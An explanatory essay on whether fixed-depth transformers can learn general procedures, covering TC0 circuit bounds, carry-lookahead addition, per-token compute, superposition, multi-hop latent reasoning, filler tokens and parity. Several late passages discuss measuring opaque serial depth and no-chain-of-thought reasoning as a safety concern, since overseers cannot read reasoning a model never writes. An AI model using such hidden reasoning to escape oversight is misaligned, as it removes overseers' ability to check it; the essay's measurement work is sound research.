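# Expressivity and learnability: whether a network that is not Turing complete can learn a general procedure

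## What it means for a network to express, learn and run a general procedure

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models, does a fixed amount of computation each time it predicts the next piece of text, whereas an ordinary computer program can loop for as long as its problem requires. Can a network with this limit still learn a general procedure, meaning one rule that gives right answers for far more inputs than the network could memorise?

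### The forward pass and the weights

The input to a transformer is a string of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives the standard description of the network for readers from logic and complexity theory. In this description, the network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in and puts out one vector per token, so an input of n tokens remains a row of n vectors throughout.

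A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. For each position the layer computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value. The score s_ij of position j for position i is the inner product of i's query with j's key, scaled by a constant. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + ... + exp(s_in))

Position i then receives the average of all the value vectors, calculated with these weights. In models that generate text, the average includes only position i and earlier positions. The other part of the layer, the feed-forward part, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets negative entries to zero and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at the last position into a prediction of the next token.

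A forward pass is one run of the network from the input tokens to its prediction. The number of layers sets the pass's serial depth, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another. A longer input has more positions and needs more arithmetic, but each layer processes all positions in parallel, and the number of layers stays the same however long or hard the input is.

The matrices hold the network's weights, billions of numbers in a large model. Training starts with random weights, runs the network on examples, measures how wrong its predictions are, and computes the gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to reduce the error. It then moves every weight a small step in that direction and repeats the process many times. After training, the weights stay fixed, but a model can still improve at a task when its input contains worked examples. This is called in-context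 learning. Capacity is how much knowledge and how many procedures one fixed set of weights can hold at once.

Expressivity concerns which functions a network can compute under some setting of its weights, whether or not training would ever find that setting. Learnability concerns which of those functions a given training method finds from a realistic amount of data and computation. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, call expressivity "a prerequisite for trainability". A network therefore cannot learn a function that no setting of its weights computes, but proving that a suitable setting exists does not show that training will find it.

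### Turing completeness and the laptop

A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an unlimited tape, following a finite table of rules. A system is Turing complete if, given unlimited time and memory, it can simulate every Turing machine, which means it can run any computer program. Nearly all programming languages are Turing complete, but a single forward pass through a network is not, because it ends after the last layer whatever the input.

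Strictly speaking, a laptop is not Turing complete either. If its memory has n bits in total, it has at most 2^n possible states. Har-Peled (2020), in lecture slides from the University of Illinois, concludes that any program with a fixed bound on its memory is a finite automaton, a machine with a finite list of states and a rule for moving between them.

Noosphere89 (2025) argued in the LessWrong post *Can a finite physical device be Turing equivalent?* that real computers should count as Turing complete despite their finite memory. One commenter, β-redex, objected that the halting problem (deciding whether a program will ever stop) is trivial for a real computer, though no program can solve it for Turing machines in general. A machine with n bits of memory that has not halted after 2^n steps has repeated a state and will loop forever. Another commenter, jbash, observed that an assembly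 program for the 6502, a chip from early home computers, cannot solve a problem that needs more than 64 kibibytes of memory. Noosphere89 replied that Turing completeness is a property of the code. Given more memory, the same program can handle larger inputs without being rewritten, whereas a finite automaton built to count to a million must be redesigned to count to two million.

Noosphere89 conceded that much of this was a dispute about definitions, and jbash has the stronger case under the conventional definition. But nobody in the exchange doubted that laptops sort lists and factor numbers by general methods, so failing the strict test does not by itself show that a device lacks general procedures. *Universality*, a page of Princeton University course notes, gives a less strict criterion for a general-purpose computer, which is that it can run different algorithms without any change to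 the hardware.

The comparison between a laptop and a transformer breaks down over the number of steps each can take. A laptop has finite memory, but it can take a trillion steps on a problem. A longer input gives a transformer's forward pass more positions to work with but no more layers, so the number of steps in a single ordinary pass stays fixed. Getting more steps requires running the network again on its own output, or building a looped model, which applies the same layers repeatedly before it gives an answer. The laptop example therefore answers the objection that only Turing-complete systems can contain general procedures, but it doesn't answer the objection that some procedures need more steps than the network has layers.

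### Universal approximation

Defenders of neural networks sometimes cite the universal approximation theorem, which seems to settle the matter in their favour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a version of the theorem in which, for any continuous function g on a closed and bounded region of inputs and any tolerance ε > 0, there is a network with a single hidden layer whose output f(x) satisfies |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε everywhere in the region. The layer may have to be very wide, and the nonlinear function in its units must be continuous and not a polynomial.

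The idea of the proof is simplest with one input x between 0 and 1. If g never changes faster than ρ per unit of x, we can cut the interval into pieces no longer than ε/ρ. The network has one hidden unit for each cut, which switches from 0 to 1 as x passes the cut. (A steep smooth curve can stand in for the switch.) The unit's output weight is the difference between g at this cut and g at the previous one. Adding g(0) to the contributions of all the units that have switched on gives the value of g at the nearest cut to the left of x, which is within ε of g(x). About ρ/ε units are enough.

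A network built this way is a table that stores the values of g at the grid points, as differences, and looks up the nearest one. With more inputs, the same method needs a cell for every combination of intervals, so the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Cutting the range of each of sixteen inputs in half already gives 2^16 = 65,536 cells. Zhao notes that the theorem doesn't specify how large the network must be, what values its weights take, or how an algorithm might find them. The theorem also guarantees nothing about the network's output outside the region, so a procedure that works inside it may fail on larger inputs.

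Better results exist for functions with suitable structure. Barron's theorem, which Zhao also presents, shows that if a function's frequency spectrum meets a certain condition, a network with k hidden units can achieve an average squared error of order 1/k without a grid. The network can be small because the function is regular, which universality alone does not guarantee.

### Why a fixed-depth transformer falls inside TC0

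Theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits to find out what a limited number of serial steps can compute. A circuit is a set of logic gates wired together without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, so depth corresponds to the number of layers in a network. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists consider a family of circuits, one for each input length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. In the classes relevant here, size may grow no faster than a fixed power of n.

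- AC0 has constant depth, with AND, OR and NOT gates that can take any number of inputs.
- TC0 is AC0 with the addition of majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.
- NC1 has gates with at most two inputs, and a depth that grows with the logarithm of n.

Each class contains the one before it. Although its circuits have constant depth, TC0 includes sorting, multiplication and division of whole numbers of any length. Majority is provably outside AC0. Most theorists believe that NC1 contains problems outside TC0, but nobody had proved it when Kolaitis and Sengupta surveyed the field in August 2026. It was even unknown then whether TC0 equals the class of all problems a computer can solve in polynomial time.

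The circuit family must also be uniform, which means that one program with very little memory can generate the circuit for length n when given n. Without this condition, the circuits for different lengths can be unrelated, and a family can "solve" problems that no algorithm solves by having the right answer for each length wired in. Uniformity is about as close as circuit theory comes to the everyday idea of a single rule.

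Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved the central result in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, whose internal values have a number of bits proportional to log n, computes only functions in uniform TC0. The proof replaces the network with a circuit, one layer at a time. A value with c·log n bits (taking logarithms to base 2) has only n^c possible settings, so a circuit of depth 3 can compute any function of it by brute force, with one AND gate for each setting and one OR gate for each output bit. Circuits of this kind compute the attention score between two positions and the feed-forward part. The circuits for all pairs of positions run in parallel, so they add size but no depth.

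What remains is the sum over all n positions inside attention. Adding up n numbers in constant depth requires majority gates, and this is the reason the bound is TC0 and not AC0. Let s be the depth of that summing circuit, which does not depend on n. Each layer needs three brute-force blocks and two sums, so a network with L layers becomes a circuit of depth

3 + (9 + 2s) × L

where the initial 3 is for turning tokens into vectors. The input length appears nowhere in the expression.

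Merrill and Sabharwal's *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) explains why the theory lets precision grow with the length of the text, even though real hardware uses a fixed 16 or 32 bits per number. To count or take a majority vote, attention must spread its weight evenly over n positions, so each position gets 1/n. With a fixed number of bits, 1/n rounds to zero once n is large enough. A theory with fixed precision would therefore describe networks that can attend only to a window of bounded length, and for such networks the class shrinks to AC0. Allowing log n bits is more generous, and Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, proved that the bound holds even when the number of bits grows as a fixed power of n.

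Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the transformer's processing of all positions in parallel, the feature that made it practical to train. They conjecture that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have a similar limit. They also say that the restriction might help learning by narrowing the set of functions that training has to search, but that they have no evidence for this.

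### What the bound leaves open

The theorem concerns one fixed network and inputs of every length. Chiang's example of a problem beyond such a network is deciding whether a formula such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1) is true. A transformer can check that the brackets match, but working out the truth value is among the hardest problems in NC1. Unless TC0 and NC1 are equal, every transformer must therefore fail on some formulas in a single pass. The theorem doesn't specify how long those formulas are, so they might have thirty symbols or thirty million.

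The bound does not rule out any function at a single input length, because every yes-or-no function of n bits has a circuit of constant depth, with one AND gate for each input whose answer is yes. The same holds for all lengths up to a fixed maximum, and Strobl and colleagues acknowledge that fixing a maximum length makes many of the classes the same. Merrill and Sabharwal also acknowledge that when n is small, their networks may easily solve the problems that the bound rules out in general.

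Strobl and colleagues nonetheless defend the study of unlimited lengths. They argue that the maximum input length keeps rising, having reached 128,000 tokens with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and that some failures that theory predicts for long inputs appear in trained models on quite short ones. The brute-force circuit also offers little reassurance, since for inputs of 50 bits it may need around 2^50 gates, or about 10^15. At the lengths people care about, the issue is how large a network of the given depth has to be, which a result about unlimited lengths does not determine.

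Merrill and Sabharwal's model excludes transformers that take their own earlier output as input. Their bound therefore does not apply to chain of thought, in which a transformer writes intermediate steps as tokens and then reads them back. With no limit on the number of steps, chain of thought makes transformers Turing complete.

Their paper also constructs, for any chosen depth, a transformer that takes as input a description of a threshold circuit of that depth and some bits, and outputs what the circuit would output on those bits. The same weights work for every circuit of that depth. The transformer therefore meets the Princeton notes' standard for a general-purpose machine, running different algorithms on unchanged hardware, even though everything it computes is in TC0.

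### Adding two 8-bit numbers

One way to add two whole numbers between 0 and 255, each written with 8 bits, is to store every answer in a table. The table has 256 × 256 = 65,536 entries of 9 bits each, or 72 kibibytes. It is always right, but it contains no method for adding. If one entry were erased, the other 65,535 would not help restore it.

The school method of adding two binary numbers goes from right to left. At position i, it adds two input bits, x_i and y_i, and a carry c_i from the position before. The sum bit is 1 if an odd number of these three are 1, and a carry goes to the next position if at least two of them are. Each carry depends on the one before it, so this method takes eight steps in a row for 8-bit numbers and n for n-bit numbers. Other methods don't have to compute the carries one after another, although, as Viola and Nethaji (2009) remark in *Arithmetic in Log-Depth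 Circuits*, "the computation of the carries appears sequential".

The way out, carry lookahead, is a standard trick of chip design. The derivation in the University of Maryland's *Fast Addition* begins with two quantities that need no carry. Let g_i be 1 when x_i and y_i are both 1, in which case position i generates a carry whatever happens to its right. Let p_i be 1 when at least one of them is 1, in which case position i passes on any carry that reaches it. Then

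c_(i+1) = g_i OR (p_i AND c_i)

Nothing has improved yet, because c_i is still on the right-hand side. But the formula for c_i can go in its place, and then the formula for the carry before that, until no carries are left. With no carry into position 0, and writing p1g0 for "p1 AND g0", the result is:

- c1 = g0
- c2 = g1 OR p1g0
- c3 = g2 OR p2g1 OR p2p1g0
- c4 = g3 OR p3g2 OR p3p2g1 OR p3p2p1g0

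The pattern continues to c8. A carry arrives at a position if some position to the right generates one and every position in between passes it on. The sum 127 + 1, or 01111111 + 00000001, is the worst case for the school method because the carry travels almost the whole width. Here g0 and p1 to p6 are all 1, so the term p6p5p4p3p2p1g0 is also 1, and the carry into the top position is available at once.

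One level of gates computes all the g's and p's, a second computes the products, and a third combines them with OR. A small fixed circuit at each position then produces the sum bit. The eight carries take 50 gates. For 64-bit numbers, the same method takes 2,206 gates at the same depth, while the table would need 2^128 entries, about 3.4 × 10^38. The depth stays constant only because gates can have many inputs. If gates could have only two, each wide gate would become a tree of small ones, and the depth would grow with the logarithm of n. Addition needs no majority gates, as Chiang notes, so it is in AC0, well within the bound on transformers.

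The 8-bit circuit adds all 65,536 pairs correctly by one rule. It is far from Turing complete, since it has no loop or memory and always finishes after the same few levels. It cannot add 9-bit numbers because it has no inputs for the extra bits, although the formulas for a wider circuit are obvious. When a network learns a solution like this, which takes fewer serial steps than the obvious method, researchers call it a shortcut. Length generalization is whether the network also gives correct answers on inputs longer than any it was trained on.

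The circuit and the table give the same answers on all 8-bit inputs, but their sizes grow differently as the inputs get longer. Training on only some of the inputs also reveals a difference, because a learner that has memorised half of the pairs can only guess at the other half, while one that has learned the carry rule gets them right.

### Three questions about any case

Disputes over whether a network can contain a general procedure tend to mix three questions, and people often treat an answer to one as an answer to all three.

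A problem's membership in TC0 does not show that a network's weights can express a procedure for solving it, even if the problem is easy, because TC0 is only an upper bound on what the network can compute. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with logarithmic precision can compute everything in TC0, but their result lets the vectors grow longer as the input does, so it describes a different network for each input length. To show that one network of fixed width can express the procedure, someone has to exhibit weights that carry it out.

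Zhao points out that the existence of a good set of weights may be irrelevant in practice if no training algorithm reaches it. If a network has room for either a lookup table or a general rule, both may fit the training data perfectly, and theorems about expressivity can't show which one it learned. Finding out requires experiments that test the network on held-out inputs and longer inputs and, where possible, inspect the mechanism inside it.

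The procedure must also fit the network's serial depth and capacity. A problem that needs a thousand steps, each dependent on the last, will not fit in a hundred layers unless there is a way to shorten the chain, as carry lookahead does for addition. Capacity is a separate constraint. Computing the carries takes only fifty gates, but a language model has to store its adder in the same weights as its grammar, its facts and all its other procedures.

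## The argument from fixed computation and shared capacity

Doubts about what fits into a forward pass spread well beyond complexity theory after 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 96 layers. The doubters agreed that transformers could do remarkable things. They questioned whether a bigger transformer would ever reach general intelligence, meaning roughly the ability to work out new problems and form new concepts as people do. Their argument has no official form, but it usually rests on four premises:

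- The number of layers fixes how many steps a forward pass can take in sequence, however hard the problem is.
- A network that could imitate any algorithm in principle may still need far too much computation to imitate a particular one.
- One fixed set of weights has to hold everything the model knows and every procedure it uses.
- General intelligence needs open-ended search, in which a system tries out candidate explanations or plans and does better the longer it looks.

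They conclude that a transformer cannot perform such a search internally, so general intelligence will need either a different architecture or a transformer with added components.

The search premise comes from everyday experience. Someone looking for a camouflaged animal in a photograph may see nothing for a minute and then suddenly find it. A student proving a theorem tries one approach, gives up and tries another. If a transformer has learned to imitate the first tenth of a second of this process, it cannot continue for another minute when the first attempt fails.

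The premise about layers is true of any ordinary transformer. The other three are harder to judge.

### Imitating an algorithm at a reasonable cost

Recurrent networks, which feed their internal state back in at every step, are Turing complete under idealised assumptions. Proponents of the argument use Monte Carlo tree search to question whether such networks can therefore do whatever a program can do. DeepMind's AlphaZero used this method to choose moves in chess and Go. The search explores possible continuations, records the results in a tree, and spends later trials on the branches that look best so far. DeepMind's engineers wrote the search by hand, and AlphaZero's neural network only judged positions and suggested moves.

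If training led a plain recurrent network to invent this search, the chips would carry out parallel matrix multiplications to simulate a serial computer, which would then run a search that the chips could have run directly in parallel. Proponents have guessed, with low confidence, that this would be about a million times slower than the engineers' version.

They are right that a network may be able to run an algorithm in principle but need far too much computation to do so in practice. The guess of a million is weaker, because it assumes that a network must run an algorithm by first imitating a general-purpose computer, and nothing about training favors that indirect method. A carry-lookahead adder, for example, computes the same sums as the school method without imitating its steps. Similarly, a network that had to look ahead in chess might learn to compare many continuations at once without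 building anything like AlphaZero's tree. Determining which algorithms need too much computation requires figures for an actual model.

### The budget for one token

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released with its weights in December 2024, has 671 billion weights. Its feed-forward parts consist of many alternative blocks, and the model picks a few of these for each token, so only about 37 billion weights take part in processing any one token. Each active weight costs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition:

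2 × 37 billion = 74 billion operations per token

Attention adds computation as the text gets longer because it compares positions with each other. The model has 61 layers with two parts each, so it can pass a result through at most 122 stages in sequence. Kimi K2, a larger open-weight model from Moonshot AI, also has 61 layers. It has about a trillion weights, but only 32 billion are active on each token.

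A laptop core that performs three billion simple operations a second would take about 25 seconds to do 74 billion. It could do them one at a time, each using the result of the one before. DeepSeek-V3 has to do the same number in 122 batches, averaging about 600 million each, and the operations within a batch run mostly in parallel.

The per-token figure leaves out the computation done on the rest of the question. The last position can use results from every earlier position, each of which also gets 74 billion operations, so a question of 1,000 tokens gets about 74 trillion operations in total. This adds no depth, because whatever is computed at an earlier position by the end of layer 30 can reach later positions only from layer 31 onwards.

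Sorting 1,000 numbers fits easily within this fixed amount of computation. A network can compare all the pairs at once, which takes about 500,000 comparisons, and count how many numbers are smaller than each one. That count gives the number's place in the sorted list. The procedure needs only two or three stages, and attention is well suited to counting.

A short look-ahead in chess also fits, at least in principle. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so there are about 30^3 = 27,000 ways to play the next three moves. That leaves about 2.7 million operations to judge each of them, if the weights could be arranged to do it. AlphaZero's own search needs too many sequential steps to fit. During training it ran 800 simulations for each move, and each simulation chose its path using what the earlier ones had found. A network with 61 layers doesn't have enough layers for hundreds of such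 rounds, each with its own evaluation of a position.

Password storage shows more clearly how a model can run out of depth before it runs out of computation. To slow down password guessing, many systems scramble the password with a hash function, then hash the result again, hundreds of thousands of times. The whole chain takes at most a few billion operations, well under what DeepSeek-V3 uses for one token. But nobody has published a way to shorten the chain, so the model would run out of layers near the start of it. Depth is therefore the tighter limit, and it rules out algorithms with many steps that nobody knows how to run in parallel.

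Safety researchers want AI companies to disclose figures of this kind. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns a definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind into a practical measure. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computational path that contains nothing a person could read, such as a written token. In an ordinary transformer, the layers limit this length, but a new architecture could greatly increase it without changing what the model writes.

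### Sharing one set of weights

Storage is only one part of capacity, and it gives little cause for concern. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained small language models on invented biographies and found that the models stored about two bits of knowledge per weight when each fact appeared about a thousand times in training. In 2025, Morris and colleagues measured about 3.6 bits per weight using random strings, which a model can only memorise. At these rates, DeepSeek-V3 could hold between 170 and 300 gigabytes. A computer program a million characters long would take up about six millionths of the lower figure.

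Both experiments measured recall, but a network has to be able to run a procedure as well as store it. For a rough estimate of the weights this takes, suppose that every logic gate gets its own unit in the feed-forward part. The vectors in DeepSeek-V3 have 7,168 entries, and each unit has a weight for every entry in each of three matrices (the simpler design has two), or about 21,500 weights in all. The 50 gates that compute the carries in an 8-bit addition would then use about 1.1 million weights. If all the model's weights were available for this, it could hold about 600,000 procedures of this size, more than 30,000 of them in the weights active on a single token.

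Real networks don't seem to give each function its own units. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained small networks to compress a list of features (properties of the input that the network represents) into a vector with fewer entries and then recover the list. When each feature was rarely present, the networks stored more features than the vector had entries, which Elhage and colleagues called superposition. A vector with two entries could hold five features, each represented by a direction pointing to one corner of a pentagon.

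Superposition works because a long vector has room for a huge number of directions that are almost perpendicular to each other. Almost perpendicular still means some interference. If the vector has d entries, two random directions of length 1 typically have an inner product of about 1/√d. Reading off one feature while k others are active therefore picks up noise of about

√(k/d)

against a signal of 1. With d = 7,168, the noise is about 0.1 when 70 other features are active, and it equals the signal when 7,168 are. On this estimate, a network can store very many procedures as long as it uses only a few of them at a time.

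Depth makes a procedure harder to share. A programmer can write a subroutine once and call it from anywhere in the program. In a transformer, a procedure in layer 20 can run at every position in the text simultaneously, but only at layer 20. If a calculation needs the procedure three times in a row, with each use depending on the previous result, the network needs three copies at different depths, whereas a looped model could reuse one. The network must also learn each copy separately, from examples in which a copy at that depth would have reduced the error.

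### Two facts in a row

Questions that require two facts are a good test of this, because the second lookup cannot start until the first has finished. Biran and colleagues studied such questions in *Hopping Too Late* (2024). To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and then to Yoko Ono. They examined the vectors inside several language models and found that the first lookup happened in early layers and the second in later ones.

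They then took questions that the models got wrong, and moved a vector from a later layer back to an earlier one, so that it went through the layers in between a second time. For up to 66% of these questions, at least one pair of layers led to the right answer. That figure is generous, since they tried many pairs. Still, it is hard to explain unless the models often had the second fact stored in layers that the calculation had already passed.

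A right answer is harder to interpret, because a model can often guess. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might correctly answer the United States without knowing her birth year, just because she is American. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoided this problem by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one they already knew.

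The need for copies at several depths might explain the difference. A real fact may appear thousands of times in the original training text, in many contexts, so it has more chances to be stored in several layers than a fact from a short round of extra training. The experiment does not establish this, and the artificial training itself could have caused the failures. The successes are firmer evidence. No text could have contained the combined answer, so these models must have done two lookups in a row within a single pass.

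Newer models do better on real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, tests models on a new set of questions that they must answer without writing a chain of thought (CoT). One question is which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death (radon, because he died at 86). Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-step questions right and 34% of the three-step ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5, so this skill does not always improve with general ability.

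Adding a third lookup reduced Gemini 3 Pro's successes by more than two fifths. Three lookups are very few for a network with dozens of layers, so the number of layers alone probably doesn't explain the drop. The more likely bottleneck is whether training has put the right facts at the right depths, and here there is evidence for the argument from shared capacity.

### Answering without written reasoning

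Mathematics problems allow longer chains than factual questions do. For *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt made models answer such problems immediately, with nothing but the number. Ten solved examples in the prompt showed the format, and where the software allowed it, the model's reply already began with the word "Answer". One set of problems consisted of random arithmetic with five to seven operations, such as

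(77 − (−56)) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × (−68)))

where // means division rounded down. The innermost product is −805. Dividing by 30 and rounding down gives −27, multiplying by −68 gives 1,836, subtracting that from −65 gives −1,901, and subtracting this from 133 gives 2,034. The sum in the first bracket can be done at any time, but the other five operations have to happen in order if one follows the expression as written. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model in late 2025, got about 47% of such problems right.

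The other set had 907 mostly easy competition problems. Greenblatt had to collect new problems because Opus 4.5 scored 80 to 90% on the well-known collections without any reasoning, and did as well on hard problems as on easy ones, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. On the new set, its success rate without reasoning fell smoothly as the problems got harder. It found that an octopus's eight tentacles can be handcuffed in pairs in 105 ways, but failed to count the eight three-digit palindromes divisible by 11. Overall, it solved 45% of the problems without reasoning and 91% when it could first write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

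Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* used scores of this kind to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long people need for problems that the model gets right half the time. The aim was to track a safety risk, since overseers cannot read reasoning that a model never writes down. Opus 4.5's horizon was between three and four minutes, based on the working time of a typical student who qualifies for the AIME, a selective American school competition. Those working times were Opus 4.5's own estimates, not timings of students, so the horizon is more useful for comparing models with each other than with people.

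Greenblatt also tested whether it helps to give a model more text before it answers, even if the text is useless. In some runs the prompt repeated the problem several times. In others it contained filler tokens, usually the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. On the arithmetic problems, Greenblatt obtained these scores:

| Model | Problem stated once | Problem stated ten times | Filler numbers up to 100 |
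|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 60.3% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7% | 17.2% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.3% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.7% | 6.8% | 6.7% |

The four strongest models all improved with repetition by far more than chance would explain, while the models in the last three rows showed no reliable change. Filler helped less consistently, and Gemini 3 Pro did much worse with it. On the competition problems, Opus 4.5 rose from 45% to 51% with either repetition or filler. Filler made of dots or meaningless Latin worked about as well as filler made of numbers.

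Opus 4.5 scored 50.4% when the prompt gave no explanation of the filler numbers and 51.1% when it described them as distractors. If the filler only changed how the model interpreted its instructions, this difference in wording should have made a larger difference to the score.

The likelier explanation is that extra tokens provide extra positions. Every layer performs operations at each position, so more positions let the network do more work in parallel. Repeating the problem also helps because attention only covers the current and earlier positions. In the first copy, the network processes the early words without access to the later ones, but every position in the second copy can draw on the whole problem. Extra positions don't add layers, which fits the modest gains. Greenblatt estimates that repetition lengthened the time horizon of the models that benefited by a factor of about 1.3,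 far less than written reasoning does.

Language models' ability to benefit from filler tokens is fairly new. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that filler tokens can match chain of thought on certain tasks. It also cited tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from them on ordinary questions and mathematics, but warned that this might not hold for larger models. Greenblatt found the first measurable gain in Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024. The architecture allowed models to use filler tokens all along, but whether they did depended on training.

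*Reading Between the Dots* (ICML 2026) studied DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 as they answered questions followed by filler, and found that attention carried information from the question into the filler positions and from there to the answer. The researchers then copied the stored attention keys and values at those positions from one example into another, and the answers swapped accordingly. This is much better evidence that the models compute something over the filler than a higher score would be. The tasks were retrieving facts, manipulating strings and combining numbers in parallel. Greenblatt's arithmetic has longer chains of dependent steps, which may be why DeepSeek-V3 gained nothing from filler there.

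### Whether search has to happen inside a pass

The premise about search remains. By 2023, people who agreed that a transformer has strict limits were drawing opposite conclusions from them.

Some observers were struck by how much a model could do with a fixed number of steps per token. GPT-3 could not reliably divide large numbers in one go, but it could write working code and a dialogue in which one character corrects another's unbalanced brackets. These observers reasoned that if such a limited machine could do these things, much of what we call intelligence must need less computation than everyone assumed, and general intelligence may be close.

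Their division example is weaker than it seems. Division is in TC0, so Merrill and Sabharwal's bound does not rule it out. A fixed-precision network must fail once the numbers are long enough, but nobody has shown that GPT-3 was near that point. Its failures are better evidence of what it had learned in training than of what it could compute. GPT-3's successes showed that some abilities take less of a network's resources than people had thought, but they could not show that this is true of the remaining abilities.

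In another exchange, about search, both sides thought that a language model probably works like a huge, approximate lookup table, in which many shallow patterns match parts of the text and each adds a little to the prediction. Both also thought that general-purpose search would not fit into such a structure. One side saw this as a reason to doubt that transformers could ever reach general intelligence. The other concluded that search must matter less than people believed, because transformers had led the field for over five years with almost no changes, despite many attempts to improve on them.

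The later experiments suggest that models do more than look up stored patterns. Lookup alone can't explain how a model combines an invented fact with a real one, and it very probably can't explain how a model gets nearly half of a set of random arithmetic expressions right. But these tasks take only a few steps, and none of the experiments found anything like an open-ended search within a single pass.

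The two sides were choosing between three claims: powerful thinking requires general search, a transformer cannot do general search in one pass, and transformers can think powerfully. These claims conflict only if all the thinking must happen in one pass. A model that writes notes and reads them back can try an idea, reject it if it fails, and try another, using the same weights and number of layers in each pass. Opus 4.5's jump from 45% to 91% came entirely from being able to write before answering.

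Even if the search premise is correct, the conclusion about architecture does not follow, because the premise concerns only what one pass can contain, while the conclusion concerns what a transformer can do. A narrower conclusion does hold for a model that must answer at once, which cannot carry out a search where thousands of trials each depend on the one before, unless someone, or training, finds a way to do most of them in parallel. Proponents also doubted that a model with fixed weights could make lasting use of new concepts, and this was still in dispute in 2026.

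## Parity: a function that transformers can express but rarely learn

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The string 10110 contains three 1s, so its parity is 1. A program that reads the string from left to right needs only one bit of memory to compute parity. The bit starts at 0 and flips at every 1. The same rule works for strings of any length.

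*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) reviews experiments in which recurrent networks learned parity easily and went on to handle longer strings, while transformers struggled. Transformers have trouble with parity because flipping any bit in the string changes the answer. Circuit theory doesn't explain the difference between the two kinds of network. Parity is outside AC0 but inside TC0, because majority gates can count the 1s, so Merrill and Sabharwal's bound does not rule out computing it in a single forward pass.

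### How little one bit can change the output

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, worked out how much one bit can affect a transformer's prediction. Suppose that a string has 1,000 positions and that all attention scores lie between −1 and 1. A position gets the most attention when its own score is 1 and all the others are −1. Its weight is then

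e / (e + 999/e) ≈ 0.0073

so even in this extreme case the position supplies less than 1% of the average. With 10,000 positions, it supplies less than 0.1%. In general, if the scores lie between −A and A, no weight exceeds e^(2A)/(n − 1), which shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

Adding layers does not remove the limit. The vector at the flipped position can change a lot, because each layer adds its result to the vector it received. But every other position attends to the flipped one with a weight of order 1/n, so the change it receives from there is also of order 1/n. The remaining positions' vectors have changed only by order 1/n, so averaging over them adds only a change of the same order. After any fixed number of layers, the change at the last position, where the network makes its prediction, is therefore still of order 1/n.

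The constant in front of 1/n grows exponentially with A, so it can be large. At A = 5, one position out of 1,000 can take 96% of the attention. This helps a lot if the task is to report the first bit, but it does little for parity, which depends on every bit. The weights sum to 1, so the average weight is 1/1,000 whatever the scores are.

Two strings that differ in one bit have opposite parities, but the network's outputs for them differ only by order 1/n. So as strings get longer, the probabilities of "odd" and "even" both approach one half. This limits the network's confidence but not its accuracy, because the network is still right if it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5001. Hahn proved a limit on accuracy only for hard attention, a simplified version in which attention reads only the position with the highest score. Like the TC0 bound, these results don't rule out a transformer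 large enough to be right on every string up to any fixed length.

### A transformer that computes parity

A transformer can be accurate without being confident, so an exact solution to parity is still possible. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built one with two layers and vectors of only nine entries. It treats the number of 1s as a position in the string.

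Take 10110 again, with a marker in front at position 0, so that n = 6 counting the marker. In the first layer, attention weights all positions equally. The average of the bits is k/n, where k is the number of 1s (here 3/6), and the average of the marker is 1/n. The feed-forward part at position i then computes

max(0, k − i − 1) − 2 × max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1)

with everything divided by n. The result is 1/n at position k and zero everywhere else, so in this example only position 3 has a flag. The second layer has two attention heads, which are copies of the attention mechanism with their own weights. One head gives more weight to odd positions and the other to even positions. Subtracting one result from the other gives a positive number if the flag is at an odd position and a negative number if it is at an even one. Position 3 is odd, so the number of 1s is odd.

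Chiang and Cholak ran this network on random strings of up to 1,000 bits. It was always correct, but it rarely gave the right answer a high probability. When n is 1,000, its final output is at most 2/n², or 0.000002, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5000005 for the right answer. In a 16-bit number format, this rounds to one half.

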